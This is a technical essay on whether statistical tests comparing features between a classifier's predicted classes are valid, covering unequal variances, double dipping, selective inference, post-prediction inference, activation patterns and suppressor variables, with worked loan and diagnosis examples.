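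Take 20 flagged instances with a standard deviation of 3 and 980 others with a standard deviation of 1. Student's t-test pools the two variances in proportion to the group sizes, which gives a pooled standard deviation of 1.07, barely more than that of the large group. The two standard errors are:

Student: 1.07 × √(1/20 + 1/980) ≈ 0.24

Welch: √(3²/20 + 1²/980) ≈ 0.67

If the means are 0.6 apart, Student's test gives a t of about 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.01, while Welch's test gives a t of 0.9 and a p-value of about 0.38. Student's standard error is far too small because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 flagged instances. If the feature were normal in each class and the population means were equal, Student's test would give a significant result in nearly half of all samples. If the standard deviations were swapped, the two standard errors would roughly swap too, and Student's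 test would miss real differences.

De Winter objects that groups with unequal variances usually have unequal means too. That may be true of most comparisons between groups of people, but an anomaly detector that flags both ends of a symmetrical feature produces groups with equal means and unequal variances. Welch's test is therefore the safer default for predicted classes of different sizes, though a small, skewed group still needs checking.

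Switching to ranks does not avoid the problem. Zimmerman (2004), in *Inflation of Type I Error Rates by Unequal Variances*, found that for many non-normal distributions, especially skewed ones, the t-test cannot cope with unequal variances even when the groups are equally large, although introductory textbooks often say it can. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test was affected as well. A permutation test of the difference in means has the same fault as Student's test. Nearly every value in a shuffled group of 20 comes from the 980 unflagged instances, so the shuffled differences vary far too little. Recalculating Welch's t at each shuffle, instead of the plain difference, helps.

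### Expected counts

The chi-squared statistic can take only certain values because it is calculated from whole-number counts. The p-value comes from a smooth curve that approximates the distribution of those values, and the approximation gets worse when the expected counts are small.

Statisticians generally trace the "rule of five" for expected counts to William Cochran's papers of the 1950s, although Cochran regarded the figure as arbitrary. In tables larger than two by two, he allowed up to a fifth of the expected counts to be below 5, provided none was below 1. For two-by-two tables, he recommended Fisher's exact test if there were fewer than 20 instances, or if there were fewer than 40 and an expected count was below 5. In 2007, Ian Campbell compared several tests for small two-by-two tables and concluded that the chi-squared test, with the statistic multiplied by (n − 1)/n, is suitable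 whenever every expected count is at least 1.

The bankruptcy example from the previous section, with its expected count of 4, shows that the rule of five can be too strict. If 4% of approved and 4% of refused applicants in the population had been bankrupt, the chi-squared test without Yates' correction would give a false positive in about 4.3% of samples, and Fisher's exact test in about 1.7%. The chi-squared test therefore stays within the intended 5% despite the low expected count, while the exact test will miss more real differences because its false positive rate is so far below 5%.

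With 20 flagged instances out of 1,000, the chi-squared test can be badly wrong. Suppose eight of the 1,000 instances have a rare feature, and one of those eight is flagged. The expected count for that cell is 0.16. Without Yates' correction, the chi-squared statistic is 4.5, with a p-value of 0.03. But if flagging had nothing to do with the feature, at least one of the eight would be flagged about 15% of the time, which is the p-value from Fisher's test. Yates' correction gives a p-value of 0.39, which is too high.

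A single instance can noticeably affect a chi-squared test even in a fairly large table. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting In‐Hospital Fall Risk Using Machine Learning With Real‐Time Location System*, compared 118 hospital patients who fell with 443 who did not (true classes, not predicted ones). They divided hospital department into four categories and reported a p-value of 0.019. The category "others" contains only one patient, who fell, and its expected counts are 0.21 for patients who fell and 0.79 for those who did not. That patient accounts for more than a third of the chi-squared statistic. Without the category, the p-value is 0.046, so the difference between departments is still just significant, but the evidence for it is weaker. Merging or leaving out such tiny categories is usually the best remedy, provided the analyst decides to do so before seeing the p-value.

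### Testing the assumptions first

Kim and colleagues used a very common procedure to choose tests for their numeric features. They ran a Shapiro–Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that the data come from a normal distribution, then used a t-test for features that looked normal and a Mann–Whitney test for the others. Many researchers similarly use Levene's test for equal variances to choose between Student's t-test and Welch's. *Statistical Conclusion Validity* notes that most introductory textbooks tell students to test assumptions formally, and argues that following this advice seriously distorts the rates of false positives and missed differences.

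An analyst who tests an assumption before relying on it hopes for a non-significant result, but *Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance tests does not suffice* argues that such a result doesn't show how strongly the data support the assumption. Skew matters most in small samples, yet with 20 flagged instances a Shapiro–Wilk test can easily miss skew that makes Welch's test unreliable. With 20,000 instances, it will detect departures from normality that make no practical difference to a t-test.

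Rochon and colleagues tested the two-stage procedure on their simulated data. For exponential data with 30 values in each group, Student's t-test had a false positive rate of 4.7% without a preliminary test. Among pairs in which both samples passed the Shapiro–Wilk test, the rate was between 10.8% and 17.0%, depending on the significance level of the preliminary test. The samples that passed still came from an exponential distribution, but they were unusual ones that happened to look normal, and the t-test doesn't have its usual error rate on such samples. When Rochon and colleagues instead subtracted each group's mean and tested the remaining differences together for normality, the rate among those that passed reached 71%.

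These figures are less serious than they sound, because few exponential samples of that size pass the normality pretest. Over all samples, including those that failed and went on to a Mann–Whitney test, the false positive rate of the two-stage procedure stayed close to 5% for every distribution the team tried. They concluded that a normality pretest is at worst unnecessary. But it can also make the procedure miss more real differences. With two exponential distributions whose means differed by a factor of two, and 30 values in each group, the t-test alone found the difference 72% of the time. The two-stage procedure found it only 61% of the time, because it nearly always switched to the Mann–Whitney test.

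This fairly mild conclusion applies to groups of equal size and to tests of normality. The evidence against testing for equal variances first is stronger. *Heteroscedasticity irrelevance when testing means difference* cites several studies in which this pretest changed the overall false positive rate, especially when the groups differed in size, as predicted classes usually do. Zimmerman (2004), in *A note on preliminary tests of equality of variances*, simulated Levene's test on groups of different sizes and found further reasons not to pretest variances.

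Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023), in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, were surprised at how critical the literature is of preliminary tests, and they describe a general setting in which checking first is an advantage. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) suggests that the poor results may be partly due to the available tests. Most are designed to detect departures from the assumptions that are mathematically convenient or very general, and statisticians have put little effort into tests for the particular departures that would mislead the main analysis.

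Even a better preliminary test would be of limited use for predicted classes, because the analyst often already knows what it would show. For example, if the classifier cuts a feature at a threshold, the feature is not normal in either class. She can decide before looking at the results to use one row per person or text, Welch's test for numeric features, and an exact or permutation test where a class is small. She should still plot each feature in both classes, since a plot may reveal a typing error or one enormous value that no choice of test would fix. If she changes the test after seeing a plot, she should report both p-values.

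## Are the p-values valid when the classifier itself made the groups?

If you draw 200 values at random from a single normal population, split them at their mean, and run a t-test between the upper and lower groups, the two means will be about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The t-statistic will be about 18.7, and the p-value will be below 10⁻⁴⁰. The split created this difference, since all the values came from the same population.

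The income row in the loan table comes from the same calculation, because the classifier cuts standardised income at zero. Its t of 18.9 differs only because of rounding. Whether that p-value can be trusted depends on what the analyst claims. Approved applicants do earn more than refused ones, but the test is not evidence that applicants' incomes form two clusters, one high and one low, with a gap between them.

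### Double dipping

Double dipping is statisticians' term for using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) traces worries about the practice back to the 1940s and quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who called it "a quiet scandal" in 1992.

It is especially common after clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar instances without recorded classes to learn from. Biologists, for example, cluster cells by the activity of their genes and then test which genes differ between the clusters. But a clustering algorithm returns clusters even when the data contain none. In *Post-clustering difference testing*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) drew 200 values from one normal distribution, clustered them into two groups and compared the groups with a t-test. They repeated this 2,000 times and found that the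 p-values were too small, which led to false positives.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found the same when they grouped 100 instances with two features of pure noise into three clusters. They also clustered 600 real memory T cells, which are all one type of immune cell, into three groups. A Wald test, which here compares the means of all the genes at once, gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups.

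Two later simulation studies measured the error. When Neufeld and colleagues clustered data without any real clusters, the ordinary 90% confidence interval for a difference in means contained the true value only 37% of the time. With strongly separated clusters, the interval contained it 90.6% of the time, because the algorithm then finds nearly the same groups whatever the noise. In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Chen and Gao (2026) report that an ordinary test rejected a true null hypothesis in 85% to 100% of their simulated data sets.

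Running the test on a separate data set does not make the p-values valid. Gao and colleagues clustered one set of instances, trained a classifier on the resulting clusters, used it to assign a second set to the clusters, and ran the Wald test on the second set only. The p-values were still far too small, because the classifier had sorted the new instances by the same values that the test then compared.

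The loan classifier does the same to held-out applicants, but Gao and colleagues were testing a different null hypothesis from the one an analyst needs to explain decisions. In their model, each measured value is a true mean plus random noise, and the null hypothesis concerns the true means. Suppose 200 patients all have the same true blood pressure, and a single reading from each differs only by chance. A rule flags everyone whose reading is above average. The flagged patients had higher readings but not higher true blood pressure, and a second reading the next day would show no difference. The t-test would badly mislead someone studying the patients, but not someone explaining the rule, because the rule acts on the readings.

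### A fixed classifier and new instances

A trained classifier is a fixed function that decides on each new applicant using only that applicant's features. If the applicants are independent, a two-sample test has the two random samples it requires, one from all the people this classifier would approve and one from all those it would refuse.

So the test of whether a feature differs between these two populations is valid, subject to the assumptions in the previous section. If the analyst tests something unrelated to the decisions, such as the last digit of each applicant's phone number, she will get a significant result about 5% of the time, as she should. For income, the null hypothesis is false by construction. The tiny p-value is correct, but the analyst could have learned that the groups differ in income by reading the classifier's code, without any data.

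The instances must really be new. If the lender used the held-out applicants to choose between several classifiers or to decide when to stop training, the classifier depends on them. The analyst can also double dip by searching plots of the held-out data for the feature that differs most and then testing that feature. Neufeld and colleagues point out that splitting the data allows any amount of unplanned exploration in one part, provided the other part is kept for the test.

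### Training instances

Some classifiers can memorise their training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, gives each new instance the class of the most similar training instance. When it classifies a training instance, the most similar one is that instance itself, so it returns the recorded class. An analyst who tests the predicted classes of the training data is therefore comparing the true classes, as the ultrasound team did in the first section, and learns nothing about how the classifier treats new instances. Flexible models that fit their training data almost perfectly have nearly the same problem.

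Suppose that in a small training set, the people who repaid are by chance a little taller than those who defaulted, with p = 0.01. The memorising classifier reproduces exactly the same height difference between its predicted classes on the training data. Among new applicants, the difference between its predicted classes could be smaller, absent or reversed.

Neufeld and colleagues measured a related error with regression trees, which divide instances into regions with similar outcomes. When the outcomes were pure noise and they used the same data to grow the tree and calculate the ordinary 90% interval for a region's average outcome, the interval contained the true value only 35.8% of the time. In another simulation, they grew the tree on some instances and calculated the interval from the others, and it contained the true value 90% of the time. But with fewer instances, the tree found the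 true regions less accurately, and sometimes a region contained no held-out instances, which made its interval infinitely wide.

An analyst who has only training instances can still report the differences as a description of those instances, but should not present the p-values as evidence about future decisions.

### A classifier fitted to noise

A learning algorithm returns a rule even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the true classes are assigned by coin flip, and an algorithm receives ten independent, normally distributed features unrelated to them. It returns a rule that adds the ten features with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, and assigns the class by whether the total is above or below zero.

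On 200 new instances, this rule is right half the time, no better than guessing. But each of the ten features differs by about 0.50 standard deviations between the predicted classes, because each contributes to the total that the rule uses. (A later section gives the general formula relating these differences to a classifier's weights.) The t-values will be around 3.7, and in most samples nearly all ten features will be significant.

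None of these results is a false positive, because the rule does use all ten features and would still use them on a million new instances. But it would be false to say that the ten features distinguish people who repay from people who default. A table of per-feature tests on predicted classes should therefore come with the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, which here would show that the rule predicts repayment no better than chance.

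### Predicted classes in place of missing true ones

Sometimes an analyst does want to learn about repayment, but recent applicants have not had time to repay. If the analyst lets the classifier fill in the missing classes and then runs the tests, they are treating predictions as real repayment records.

Of the 1,000 past applicants in the first section, the classifier approved 450 of the 750 who repaid and 50 of the 250 who defaulted. Suppose 60% of those who repaid had a savings account, against 40% of those who defaulted, and that among people with the same outcome, the classifier's errors were unrelated to having an account. Then 290 of the 500 approved applicants had an account (58%), as did 260 of the 500 refused applicants (52%). The gap between approved and refused applicants is only 6 percentage points, although the true gap between those who repaid and those who defaulted is 20.

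For income, the error is in the other direction. If approved applicants have an average standardised income of 0.80 whether or not they repaid, and refused applicants have −0.80, then the people who repaid average 0.16 and those who defaulted average −0.48. The true gap is 0.64, but the gap between the predicted classes is 1.60. Adding more applicants would shrink the p-values without reducing the bias. Miao, Miao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Assumption-Lean and Data-Adaptive Post-Prediction Inference* that using predicted outcomes directly in this way is likely to produce false positives.

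The remedies all need some instances with true classes. In 2020, Wang, McCormick and Leek proposed modelling the relation between predicted and true outcomes in a small sample that has both, then using that model to correct the analysis of the rest. Motwani and Witten (2023) showed in *Revisiting inference after prediction* that the method gives valid results only under strong conditions that rarely hold, for instance when the original prediction model has learned the true relation perfectly. *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) describes a generalisation that McCormick and Leek also worked on.

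Motwani and Witten found that another method, prediction-powered inference, controls the false positive rate however bad the predictions are. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. To estimate an average, an analyst takes the average prediction over the instances without true classes, then adds the average error (truth minus prediction) in the sample with true classes. For example, the loan classifier might predict that 50% of 10,000 new applicants will repay. If it also predicted 50% in the sample of 1,000, but 75% repaid, the analyst adds 25 percentage points and gets a corrected estimate of 75%.

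Better predictions give narrower intervals. For this classifier, which is right only 65% of the time, the 95% interval would be about ±3.5 percentage points. The 1,000 true outcomes alone would give ±2.7, so the analyst would do better without the predictions. With a classifier that was right 95% of the time, the interval would be about ±1.6.

Several later methods try to avoid losing precision when the predictions are poor. Miao and colleagues adapt the correction to the data, and *Prediction De-Correlated Inference* (2023) claims to do consistently better than an analysis of the true outcomes alone. *Task-Agnostic Machine-Learning-Assisted Inference* (2024) offers a correction that an analyst can add to almost any existing statistical routine, whereas earlier corrections were limited to basic tasks such as linear regression. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) is among the latest work in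 this area. An analyst who only wants to describe the classifier's decisions needs none of these corrections, because those decisions are her outcome of interest and she has all of them.

### Selective inference

Statisticians have developed selective inference to test whether the groups themselves are real, a question that new instances do not help answer. The method compares the result only with possible data sets that would have led to the same test.

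For example, suppose an analyst calculates a z-statistic (like t, but with a known standard deviation) for each of twenty independent features and tests only the largest, which is 2.5. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.006. But she would not have tested this feature if another had come out higher, and the second-largest z-statistic was 2.0. So she should consider only the cases in which this feature's z-statistic is above 2.0. If the null hypothesis is true, it is above 2.0 about 2.3% of the time and above 2.5 about 0.62% of the time. The selective p-value is therefore 0.62/2.3, or about 0.27. If the second-largest z-statistic had been 0.5, the selective p-value would have been 0.02.

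For clusters, the selection is the event that the algorithm returned these particular groups. Gao and colleagues vary only the distance between the means of two clusters, holding the rest of the data fixed. They rerun the algorithm at different distances and note where it returns the same clusters. In one of their examples, the means are 4 apart, and the same clusters come back at every distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value is the probability of a distance of at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8, if the true means are equal.

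The same steps work for the 200 values cut at their mean. Suppose the halves are equally large, their means are 1.60 apart, and the population's standard deviation is known to be 1. If the value closest to the cut is 0.005 away from it, the halves can move closer together by only 0.01 before a value crosses over and the groups change. The analyst must therefore ask how probable a gap of at least 1.60 is, given that it is at least 1.59. Both gaps are extremely improbable for two random groups of 100, but the ratio of their probabilities is about 0.45. This ratio is the p-value, so the test provides no real evidence for two populations. If there had been a wide empty stretch between the halves, they could have moved much closer together without changing the groups, and the p-value would have remained tiny. Hivert and colleagues therefore interpret their version of the test as a measure of how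 separable two clusters are.

On the 600 memory T cells, the selective p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70, whereas the Wald test had given values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. When Gao and colleagues mixed three cell types, the selective p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the test can still find real differences.

### What it can handle, and at what cost

Each clustering algorithm needs its own derivation, because the mathematics depends on how the algorithm forms its groups. Gao and colleagues covered hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the test to k-means, which assigns each instance to the nearest of k centres. Both tests compare all features at once. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) derives a test for one feature at a time, which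 corresponds to a per-feature table.

Two papers from 2026 relax important restrictions. Many biologists now use a neural network to compress their data before clustering. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to test the original features one at a time after such a step, but the network must have been trained on independent data. If it was trained on the data under test, the training is also part of the selection, which the paper's theory does not cover.

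The earlier tests also assume that the analyst knows how much the features vary and how they are correlated. In practice she has to estimate this from the data. If the data contain real clusters, the differences between them inflate the estimate and hide real effects. The 2026 test by Chen and Gao needs no such estimate, but it tests the stricter null hypothesis that all the instances in the two clusters share one mean.

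Selective tests can miss clear differences between clusters. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 female penguins by bill and flipper length. For two clusters of the same species, the selective p-value was 0.59, while the Wald test wrongly gave 0.004. But three pairs of clusters from different species had selective p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71, although they looked well separated in a plot. The selective test compares the observed distance between two clusters only with distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In these three pairs, the observed distance was close to the smallest of those, so it did not count as unusually large. This can happen when a third cluster lies between the two, because they would run into it if they moved closer together. Hivert and colleagues avoid this problem by testing neighbouring clusters and combining the p-values.

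To make the p-value calculable, the k-means test uses only data sets in which the algorithm goes through the same sequence of steps, rather than all those in which it ends with the same clusters. This restriction also loses some power. Mizui and colleagues, and Chen and Gao in their 2026 test, avoid it and report higher power.

### Other ways to split the data

Data thinning divides each value instead of the set of instances. With a table of gene counts, the analyst can toss a coin for each counted molecule to assign it to one of two new tables. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, the two tables are independent. She can then cluster the cells using one table and run ordinary tests on the other. Every cell appears in both tables, so she doesn't need a classifier to transfer the clusters. But she has to know what kind of distribution the data follow, and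 she can't thin a yes-or-no feature such as home ownership.

Wang, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering*, split the instances in half, then cluster and test each half separately. A feature with t-values of 6 and 5 in the two halves scores 11, while one with 4 and −3 scores −7 because the signs differ. Features without a real difference should score above and below zero equally often, so if five features score below −8 and a hundred score above 8, about five of the hundred are probably false positives. The method matches clusters across the halves by checking whether the differences are in the same direction across the features as a whole. With a single feature, this matching always gives the two t-values the same sign, so the method could not detect that the 200 values cut at their mean came from one population. It needs many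 features that are not too closely related. A single split can be unlucky, so Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with many random splits.

Neufeld and colleagues compared several of these approaches on blood cells whose types were known. With 1,000 cells of one type, selective p-values from Chen and Gao's single-feature test were spread fairly evenly, as they should be, and those from thinning were somewhat too small, probably because the counts did not quite follow the assumed distributions. But the selective test's results varied with the random starting point of the k-means algorithm, and were much worse when the team prepared the data slightly differently. With 1,999 cells of two distinct types, ordinary tests found 800 of 1,000 genes significant at the 0.01 level, and the corrected methods found between 644 and 714.

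## Do the significant features match those the classifier uses?

All three features in the loan table are significant, but the classifier uses only income. It approves everyone with an above-average income and nobody else. Home ownership is significant in the chi-squared test because owners tend to earn more. Of the 102 owners, 60 (59%) have above-average incomes and are therefore approved, compared with 40 of the 98 non-owners (41%).

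Home ownership and years at address are proxy features here. The classifier does not use them, but each is correlated with a feature it does use.

### How large a difference to expect

Many classifiers are linear. They multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results to get a score, and compare the score with a threshold. The loan classifier is linear, with a weight of 1 on income and 0 on everything else. Suppose the features are jointly normal, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a normal curve, and the threshold is the average score. The differences in feature means between the predicted classes are then

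δ = 2√(2/π) · Σw / √(wᵀΣw)

Here w is the list of weights and δ is the list of differences, one for each feature. Σ now means the covariance matrix, not a sum. It is a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together, with each feature's variance on the diagonal. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one feature and the score, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the score.

The score is normal and cut at its mean, so its gap is exactly 2√(2/π) standard deviations, or about 1.6, as in the previous section. For jointly normal features, a feature's average changes linearly with the score, with a slope equal to the feature's covariance with the score divided by the score's variance. Multiplying the score's gap by this slope gives the formula for the feature's difference.

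In other words, the difference is about 1.6 times the feature's standard deviation times its correlation with the score. Years at address has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with income, so the expected difference is 0.48, which matches the gap in the loan table. The formula also explains the difference of 0.50 for the classifier fitted to noise in the previous section, since each of its ten features has a correlation of about 0.32 with the total.

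Moving the threshold changes only the constant. If the lender approved just the top 2% of scores, the constant would be about 2.5 instead of 1.6 for every feature. A more general result holds even if the features aren't normally distributed and the rule isn't linear. If the classifier approves a share p of instances, the difference in a feature's means equals the feature's covariance with the decision (coded 1 or 0) divided by p(1 − p). The t-test therefore tests whether the feature varies together with the decision, for whatever reason.

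When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, Σw is just a multiple of w, and the differences are proportional to the weights. Otherwise they generally are not. Suppose the lender changes the classifier so that it deducts something for years at address, which still has a correlation of 0.3 with income:

| Weight on income | Weight on years at address | Difference in income | Difference in years at address |
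|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1.56 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 1.52 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.39 | −0.33 |

With a weight of −0.2, the classifier penalises people for staying at one address, yet the people it approves have stayed longer on average. With a weight of −0.3, the penalty cancels the effect of the correlation, so the t-test would show no real difference however many applicants were included. The difference has the same sign as the weight only when the penalty is larger still.

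Unequal variances are a smaller problem. If income is measured in pounds rather than thousands of pounds, the equivalent weight is a thousand times smaller and the difference in means is a thousand times larger. Standardising the features removes this mismatch but doesn't change the correlations.

### Activation patterns

Brain researchers met the same mismatch when reasoning in the opposite direction, from a classifier's weights to the data. They often train a linear classifier on recordings from many electrodes and take a large weight as a sign that the brain activity of interest is present at that electrode. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this inference can be quite wrong.

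In one of their examples, two classes differ in the average of channel 1 but not of channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 2 contains no information about the class, but the classifier can use it to remove noise from channel 1.

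To fix this, they convert the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal behind the score appears in each channel. For a classifier with one score, the pattern is Σw / (wᵀΣw). Its entries are the slopes from the derivation above, so for normally distributed features, the differences between predicted classes equal the pattern times a constant. In the two-channel example, the pattern is zero for channel 2.

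Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues also simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels, in which they knew where the signal was, and correlated several estimates with the true pattern. The correlations were 0.96 to 0.99 for activation patterns and for the plain covariance between each channel and the true class, but only 0.44 to 0.76 for the weights of three kinds of logistic regression. Testing one feature at a time therefore located the signal much better than reading the classifier's weights did.

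Each channel's correlation with the class scored 0.87, lower than the covariance. In one corner of the grid, the signal overlapped with a strong distractor, which added noise that lowered the correlation but not the covariance. A t-value depends on the correlation, so ranking features by t has the same weakness. Where all features share a unit, as electrodes do, the differences in means show more reliably where the signal is.

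Another of their results is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn about a classifier from these differences. If an analyst fits a linear classifier by ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the *true* class. The table for the predicted classes will then show much the same relative differences as the table for the true classes, even if the classifier is not very accurate. (The equivalence is only approximate for classifiers trained in other ways, for example with a penalty on large weights.)

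### When a proxy belongs in the explanation

Some feature attributions also give credit to proxies. The Shapley values in the first section came from the interventional version of the method, which fills in hidden features independently of the revealed ones. The observational version fills them in using their correlations with the revealed ones. Suppose the score is income, and an applicant is one standard deviation above average in both income and years at address. The interventional version gives income 1 and years at address 0. In the observational version, revealing her years at address before her income raises her expected income by 0.3. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be revealed gives income 0.85 and years at address 0.15.

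According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, because the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management, because the interventional one runs the model on combinations of values that never occur. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as still "a source of controversy".

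Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the application. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while observational values gave it some and reduced the credit given to the other features. Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values can help detect bias, because a model can depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates even after the feature is removed. They add that simpler analyses of correlation can also reveal this dependence. A chi-squared test of sex against a lender's decisions is one such analysis.

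In another experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment does not care which of several correlated genes the lasso happened to keep. A method that also reports proxies is therefore useful to her, but not to a loan applicant who wants to know which features the lender's classifier uses.

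### When the classifier uses a feature and the tests miss it

Suppose a fraud detector flags an order when the billing and delivery addresses are in different regions. There are two regions, north and south, and the four combinations are equally common. This is an exclusive-or rule because it flags an order when exactly one of the addresses is in the north. Half of the flagged orders have a northern billing address, as do half of the others, and the same is true of delivery addresses. The two features together determine every decision, but neither feature predicts the decision alone, so a chi-squared test on either one will be significant only as often as expected by chance.

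The tests find no difference in either address only because both are evenly split between north and south. If 60% of billing addresses were northern, and delivery addresses were still evenly split and independent of them, 40% of flagged orders would go to the north, compared with 60% of the rest. The billing address would still show no difference. Someone reading the results would conclude that the detector uses the delivery address and ignores the billing address, when it treats the two identically.

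The t-test also misses differences in spread, such as those produced by the anomaly detector mentioned earlier, which flags both ends of a symmetrical feature. If the detector flags every value of a standardised normal feature above 1 or below −1, the flagged values have a standard deviation of about 1.59 and the rest about 0.54. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would easily detect this difference.

Even that test fails when the classes differ only in how two features are related. Suppose a rule approves people who are above average on both of two independent normal features, or below average on both. Each feature then has the same distribution among approved and refused people. The correlation between the features is about +0.64 among the approved and −0.64 among the refused, but no test of a single feature can detect this difference.

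In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) measured an effect of this kind, though they compared two data sets rather than two predicted classes, because they wanted to detect when new data make a model behave differently. Each data set had 50,000 instances and two normally distributed features, which were uncorrelated in one set and had a correlation of 0.2 in the other. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests comparing each feature between the two sets gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The team then trained a model to predict the product of the two features plus a little noise, calculated SHAP values for both data sets, and ran the same test on those, which gave p-values of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸. When a model depends on a product, each feature's contribution depends on the other's value, so a change in their correlation alters the distribution of the SHAP values.

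They also ran the reverse case by shifting a third feature that was unrelated to the target. The test on the feature itself detected the shift, but the tests on the SHAP values and the predictions did not. These two cases repeat the failures in the loan and fraud examples. An analyst should be careful about using this method to compare predicted classes, though. An instance's SHAP values add up to its output (apart from a constant), so they are bound to differ between classes formed from that output.

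### Suppressor variables

The most disputed case is a feature that a classifier uses to remove unrelated variation from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both.

To put numbers on this, suppose the normal level is 10 for women and 13 for men, and that the disease adds 3. A reading of 13 then indicates disease in a woman and health in a man. If H is the normal level for the patient's sex, and Z is 3 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, the classifier receives two features:

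X₁ = Z + H (the reading)

X₂ = H (the normal level)

The score X₁ − X₂ equals Z. By flagging every score above 1.5, the classifier diagnoses everyone correctly.

If half the patients are women, and half of each sex are ill, the reading, X₁, averages 14.5 among flagged patients and 11.5 among the others. The normal level, X₂, averages 11.5 in both groups, so a t-test on X₂ will show no difference, even though the classifier needs X₂ to diagnose patients correctly. X₂ is a suppressor variable, meaning it is unrelated to the disease but improves the diagnosis by cancelling an irrelevant part of X₁.

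The same cancellation occurs more generally. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible classifier for two features with normally distributed noise, where only one feature is related to the class. The other feature gets a non-zero weight whenever the noise is correlated, but its activation pattern is exactly zero. The better a classifier corrects for a suppressor, the less likely a t-test is to detect the suppressor. If the diagnostic classifier deducted too little for men, it would tend to flag more men, and the test could detect that.

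### Should an explanation report a suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think that a method that rates X₂ as important misleads the people who rely on it. They propose a condition called the statistical association property, which a method meets if it gives non-zero importance scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target (here, the disease).

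They argue from the purposes explanations are supposed to serve. A doctor compares the highlighted features with what she knows about the disease, a researcher looks for new leads, and a hospital looks for something it can treat. All three assume that an important feature is related to the disease, which is false for a suppressor.

The diagnostic classifier shows how misleading this can be. An ill woman with a reading of 13 has a score of 3, which is 1.5 above the average score. Her reading equals the average for all patients, so its interventional Shapley value is zero. Her normal level of 10 is 1.5 below average, so it gets the whole +1.5. A doctor could easily take this to mean that the patient is at risk because she is a woman, although women are ill no more often than men. The observational version gives each feature 0.75, which is hardly better.

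Haufe, Wilming and colleagues go further and question whether a model like this "uses" the suppressor at all. The output is independent of the suppressor, and they say that intervening on the suppressor would not change the output. This is true of an intervention in the world. If the same patient had been a man, his reading would also have been 3 higher, and the score would have been the same. But a clerk who enters the wrong sex changes X₂ without changing X₁. The score then falls from 3 to 0, and the classifier misses an ill woman. Much of the dispute depends on which of these two changes an explanation should describe.

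Others want the explanation to describe the model. Part of their view is the sensitivity axiom, which requires that a feature get some credit if two inputs differ only in that feature and the model's predictions for them differ. A suppressor meets this condition, so it must get credit. Chen and colleagues don't discuss suppressors, but they argue that explanations should be "true to the model" in most applications, including loans. A refused applicant wants to know what she would have to change, and the answer depends on the lender's model.

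They tested this with records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional rankings than with observational ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because for a linear model such as theirs, a feature's interventional value is the change in the score from setting that feature to its average. The interventional ranking was therefore almost certain to do better.

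I think the clerk's error is a better argument for this side, because it gives the hospital a practical reason to know that the classifier depends on the recorded sex. Moving the classifier to a country where the normal levels are different gives another such reason. If an explanation mentioned only the reading, the hospital would have no warning of either problem.

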